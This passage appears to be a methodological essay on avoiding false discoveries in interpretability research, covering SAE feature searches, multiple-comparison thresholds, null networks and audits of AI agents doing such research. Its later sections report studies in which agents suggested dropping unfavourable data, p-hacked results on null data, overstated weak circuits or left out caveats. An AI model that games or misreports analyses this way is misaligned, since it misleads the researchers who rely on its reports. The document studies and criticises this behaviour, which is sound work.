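*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of non-identifiability. One is underspecification, where many explanations fit the same observations, as with the latents for praise and exclamation marks that were equally strong on every review. The other is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour. Suppose two components both carry the number $x$ and the output is the larger of the two. A circuit with either component alone works perfectly, and ablating just one of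 them from the network changes nothing. If a computation had 20 steps, each with two such alternatives, there would be $2^{20}$, or about a million, equally small circuits.

For underspecification, the paper recommends restricting the kinds of explanation researchers allow. Overdetermination requires further tests of the network, usually with more targeted interventions. In the example with two components, ablating both at once shows that they are redundant, so the correct conclusion is that either one is enough.

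If two explanations give the same answer to every question a researcher asks, more data of the same kind cannot show which is right. Their total errors stay equal whether the researcher asks ten questions or a million, so someone who initially thought the first explanation twice as likely as the second would have no reason to change their mind. If the explanations differed on even one question in a hundred, 1,000 random questions would include about ten on which they differ.

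A search for the polynomial of an algebraic number does not have this problem, because the polynomial of lowest degree is unique apart from constant multiples. The golden ratio, for example, is a root of many polynomials, including $x^2-x-1$ and $x^3-2x^2+1$, and the lowest possible degree is 2. If two different quadratics beginning with $x^2$ both had it as a root, subtracting one from the other would leave a polynomial of lower degree with the same root, which is impossible. So if two searches return quadratics that are not multiples of each other, at least one is wrong, and checking enough digits will reveal the error. No similar argument works for circuits. In the example with two components, both circuits are correct and as small as possible, yet they have no component in common.

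## What should an automated search show before it reports a feature?

Each test described so far catches some false finds and misses others, so a search needs several of them. Imagine a program that looks for latents tracking any of 200 concepts, such as sarcasm or Portuguese text, in a language model with 26 layers. Each layer has an SAE with 65,536 latents. For every concept the program has 10,000 independent texts, half of them with the concept and half without, and it correlates each latent's activity with the label. The search size is

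$$26 \times 65{,}536 \times 200 \approx 3.4\times10^8.$$

At the customary threshold of 0.05, about 17 million pairs of a latent and a concept would pass by luck.

### Counting the candidates

The first step is to record every candidate the program tried, including the ones it abandoned. The record doesn't remove false finds by itself, but it gives the count needed to set the threshold. Storing all 340 million correlations takes only about 1.4 gigabytes. Researchers are more likely to lose track of whole variants of the search. If they tried three ways of summarizing a latent's activity over a text on each of two collections of texts, then kept the most promising combination, the search was six times as large, about $2\times10^9$ correlations.

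The second step is to set the threshold from that count. For the original search, the Bonferroni correction sets the p-value threshold at $1.5\times10^{-10}$. The correlation must then be about 6.4 standard errors from zero, which is 0.064 with 10,000 texts. Counting the abandoned variants raises the required correlation only to 0.067. Unreported attempts do more harm in a small search, because the required correlation rises from 0.020 for a single test to 0.035 for the best of 100.

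The threshold removes chance matches but also excludes some weak features. A latent with a true correlation of 0.05 would pass only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for one at 0.073. Controlling the false discovery rate instead would recover some of the weak features.

### Texts the search never saw

Suppose 5,000 pairs pass. The program then tests them on fresh texts. This removes chance matches that passed because the p-values were wrong, for instance because some of the original texts were near-copies of one another. It also gives an unbiased estimate of each correlation. In the first test, a latent with a true correlation of 0.05 can pass only if chance raises its measured value above the threshold of 0.064. With another 10,000 texts per concept, the threshold for 5,000 tests is 0.044. This requires up to two million more labels.

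An automated search should include deliberate counterexamples among its test texts, because fresh texts from the same source will not expose a systematic near-match. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find the best latent for a given concept. One agent, Claude Opus 5, found a latent whose activation reached 33 on sentences about cats. It then tested "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", on which the activation reached 44 and 25, and correctly rejected the latent because it was detecting the letters "cat". Three other agents were less careful and chose latents for Portuguese that did not respond to a new Portuguese sentence about rain but did respond to an English warranty statement.

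The confirmation texts can be used only once. If the researchers adjust the search after seeing the results, those texts become part of the search. Such reuse is easy to hide. In an example from *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a report dropped a warning that the same data had been used both to choose a model and to evaluate it, and all three AI auditors missed the omission.

Registering a plan in advance is weak protection too, because anyone can query a released model repeatedly before registering. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the analysis for a model that does not exist yet. This would work for a claim such as "middle layers have latents for sarcasm", but not for a claim about one numbered latent, which has no obvious counterpart in the next model.

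### Comparing whole searches with null networks

A latent that simply responds to one word can pass every check so far, as latents in random networks do. To find out whether the network's training contributed anything, the program has to run the same search on null networks.

With 100 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. A Bonferroni correction for 340 million pairs requires a p-value no higher than about $1.5\times10^{-10}$ for each pair, which would take about 6.8 billion null networks. Testing each pair separately would make little sense anyway, because latent number 500 in one SAE has no counterpart in an SAE for another network.

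The solution is to compare whole searches. The program runs all 340 million tests on each null network and keeps only the highest correlation. If the best correlation in the trained network beats all 100 of these, the p-value for the whole search is 1/101. No further correction is necessary, because each null search had just as many chances to produce a high score. Individual latents can pass as well. A latent that beats the fifth-highest of the 100 null scores has at most four null scores at or above it, so its p-value is at most

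$$\frac{1+4}{101} \approx 0.0495.$$

If training made no difference, the chance that even one latent would pass is at most 5 per cent.

Easy concepts can make this comparison too strict for harder ones. Even a random network gives Portuguese words distinctive vectors, so its best latent for Portuguese might reach a correlation of 0.95. A latent for sarcasm would then have to exceed 0.95, although the best null latent for sarcasm might reach only 0.15. Testing each concept separately would solve this but would take about 4,000 null networks.

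With 100 null networks, the program can put the concepts on a common scale. For each concept, it takes the best correlation in each of the 101 networks (the trained network and the 100 null networks), subtracts the average of these correlations and divides by their standard deviation. A network's score is then the largest of its 200 rescaled values, one for each concept. A correlation with sarcasm now counts as a strong find if it is far above the null networks' best correlations with sarcasm.

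*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that null tests don't have to take much compute. Several take one run of the network or less, and 20 null networks are enough for a p-value of 1/21, just below 0.05. Some of these tests take more compute with SAEs, because new SAEs must be trained for each null network. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU to train each SAE, with dictionaries slightly larger than the ones here. At that rate, training new SAEs for all 26 layers would take 312 GPU-hours per null network, or 6,240 for 20.

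| Null | Question it answers | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Could luck produce this score? | No new run of the network |
| Random rotation of a layer's activations | Do the SAE's particular directions matter? | One run or less |
| Random weights in one layer | Does the training of that layer matter? | One run, if the SAE stays the same |
| Partly random SAE | Does learning the dictionary matter? | 12 GPU-hours per layer |
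| Random weights throughout | Does the training of the network matter? | 312 GPU-hours |

The versions that take less compute can make the trained network look better than it is. An SAE trained on normal activations will fit rotated or randomized ones badly, so its latents may score poorly even if the information is still there. Only the version in the last row trains a separate SAE on the null network, which makes it the fairest test of whether training created a feature. Shuffling the labels controls only for chance matches, most of which the threshold has already removed.

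### Reruns, interventions and scope

The fifth step is to rerun the search with new SAE seeds and more texts. The new seeds remove latents that exist only because of one SAE's random starting weights. Each seed takes another 312 GPU-hours, or less if the researchers retrain only the layers with finds. A latent that fails to recur may still be real, since another SAE may split it into two. Using 40,000 texts per concept lowers the limit for chance correlations from 0.064 to 0.032, while a real correlation of 0.07 stays about the same.

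The first five steps don't show that the network uses the latent, so the sixth is to intervene on it. This filters out latents that match a real pattern but play no part in the output. Gradients can first estimate the effect of every latent at once, with little compute. Ablating the 100 latents with the best estimates on 500 prompts each then takes 50,000 runs. Steering tests also need a control. Tan and colleagues also steer with a random vector of the same length, and count only the effect beyond that result or the unsteered model's, whichever is higher.

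The last step is to state the scope, which takes little effort and removes claims that go beyond the evidence. A careful report might say that a latent in layer 12 tracks praise in English film reviews, that ablating it makes "great" less likely after favourable reviews, and that nobody has tested it on other languages or kinds of text.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a fuller list of what researchers should report:

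- the behaviour they are explaining, and on which inputs
- the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they considered and how they measure error
- how much error remains in the best explanation
- whether other explanations do equally well, in which case they should report the whole group
- how much the result varies with seeds, datasets, checkpoints and choices in the analysis
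- which null networks they used and which alternatives remain open.

The imagined search is limited to single-latent explanations. If the model spreads sarcasm over 20 latents, the remaining error will show that the best single latent predicts it poorly. Researchers can still choose a question that favours their preferred answer. The paper accepts this but argues that the choice should be visible, so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

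### When AI agents do the searching

AI agents now carry out many of these steps, and extra attempts take very little work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps to analyse product experiments. With the agent, analysts' working hours no longer limit how many comparisons anyone tries. In some sessions, the agent suggested dropping the results from unfavourable days.

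The number of candidates an agent examines closely can be far below the true search size. In Tan and colleagues' tests, ten agents each looked for 20 concepts in SAEs with 131,072 latents. On average, an agent directly compared between 14 and 80 latents per concept and submitted one. But it first wrote some texts and searched the whole dictionary for the latents that responded most to them. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran such a search about seven times per concept, so its search size was closer to a million than to the 67 latents it compared.

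The best agents scored 93 at separating texts with a concept from texts without it, close to the expert reference latents' 99. In steering, the best agent scored 31 and the references scored 58. The steering gap is partly due to some references coming from a public list of latents known to steer well. Agents also misread their own results. For Portuguese, Claude Opus 5 submitted a latent that responded more strongly to an English translation (4.5) than to the Portuguese original (3.8).

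Agents that explain circuits also go through many hypotheses. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) proposes three to five hypotheses per round and takes 4.5 rounds on average, or roughly 14 to 23 hypotheses for each component, some of them probably repeats. Its explanations often matched published ones, but the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, could describe the published circuit for the Mary-and-John task without running experiments, so a match doesn't independently confirm an explanation. Some mismatches came from problems in the published work. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token, but it attended most strongly to that token in only 42 per cent of 150 texts.

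*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people, using an agent that reran the code. More than 90 per cent had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80 per cent had a problem with consistency or with following instructions. These figures overstate the number of wrong conclusions, because a project was counted if it failed a single item in any of three runs, and the items included faults such as repetitive code.

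Some of the errors were serious, though. One agent wrote that its results strongly supported a circuit that retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance. Another called a circuit important even though removing it did less damage than removing random components. A third calculated its main score on only the first 20 examples and didn't say so. The checking agent agreed with human experts more than 80 per cent of the time, but only about 45 per cent when it could not access or run the code.

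The source of a hypothesis also matters. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested machine-generated hypotheses about how agents' behaviour changed during training. Of the hypotheses from a language model's summaries, 21 per cent were both interpretable and useful for prediction, compared with 45 per cent (9 of 20) of those from single latents and 90 per cent of those from groups of related latents.

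### Why the final report is not enough

Even a careful reader can't tell from a report how many alternatives its author discarded. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each AI agent try 100 analyses of a dataset and report one. One agent's work took about 15 minutes and cost 1.68 dollars. The agents were given opposing beliefs, for example about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, but were not told to reach a particular result. They tended to reach conclusions that matched their beliefs, even on data where the researchers had randomly broken any link between immigration and attitudes. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of the reported analyses, and most human experts agreed for 31 of the 40 they examined. The problem was how the agents chose among the 100 analyses, which readers can see only in the log.

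Agents can keep such logs more easily than people. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* records every hypothesis, measurement and intervention. It tests all latents with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, then has a language model screen the candidates, and 0.2 to 4 per cent survive. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that agents usually produce reasonable hypotheses but often fail to test them properly. It recommends leaving failed and unfinished experiments visible to human reviewers.

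Asking the agent to correct its own p-values does not solve the problem. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported significant results between 54 and 98 per cent of the time. Some corrected for multiple tests, but they had chosen which tests to include after looking at the data.

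Gunsilius and colleagues instead measure how strongly the choice depends on the result. After an agent reports a p-value $u$, they draw random subsamples of the data and run the agent's analysis on each. They then restart the agent on some of the subsamples and see whether it picks the same analysis again. Let $a_1$ be how often it does so where the p-value is at most $u$, and $a_0$ how often it does so elsewhere. The corrected p-value is

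$$\frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1+(1-u)\,a_0}.$$

If the agent's choice of analysis doesn't depend on the result, $a_1 = a_0$ and the p-value stays at $u$. But suppose the agent reports a p-value of 0.01, and picks the same analysis 60 per cent of the time when the result looks that good ($a_1 = 0.6$) and 5 per cent of the time otherwise ($a_0 = 0.05$). The corrected p-value is then 0.11.

In one set of simulations, the correction reduced the share of analyses with false positives from nearly all to about 5 per cent. It took 640 restarts per analysis, and 19 of the 99 analyses never recurred, so there was nothing to estimate for them. The method suits an economist with a single survey, but a researcher studying a language model can usually collect more text, so testing on fresh text is simpler and takes less computation.

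### Objections to strict standards

Researchers need freedom to explore because nobody knows in advance which latents will be interesting, and they would find very little if they had to justify every look at the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that only generates hypotheses. But an exploratory report would do better to leave out the p-value and say how many candidates the search covered, because calling a result exploratory does not make its p-value valid. Gunsilius and colleagues told their agents to discuss the exploratory nature of their findings, and the agents still reported misleading p-values.

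A strict threshold also misses rare features. In the imagined search, a latent that is active only on texts with the concept must be active on at least 34 of them to pass, because 33 matches could too easily occur by chance among 340 million pairs. A latent active on one text in a thousand would be active on only about ten texts in the search, so it could never pass.

A search should be lenient when it selects candidates and strict when it confirms them. If the researchers pick the 100 most promising rare latents without any threshold and test them on new texts, 12 active texts are enough for each latent, provided all 12 contain the concept. That takes about 12,000 new texts instead of 34,000. The researchers can label fewer texts by running unlabelled text through the model and labelling mainly the passages where one of the 100 latents is active. Some rare features will still go unreported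 as findings, but the researchers can publish them as candidates for others to test.

Other people care less whether a latent is a true feature than whether it is useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly supports this view but points out that measures of usefulness need null comparisons too. In Korznikov and colleagues' probing test, for example, random directions did almost as well as trained ones.

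Still, a modest claim needs fewer checks. Someone who only wants to sort film reviews can skip the ablations, but should check that the latent beats simpler methods, such as counting favourable words. Editing the latent to change the model's behaviour does require the interventions, as well as a check on what else the edit changes. In Tan and colleagues' search for a latent about property listings, Kimi K3 chose one that steered the model more strongly than the competing choices, but also raised the share of garbled outputs from 32.5 to 52.5 per cent.
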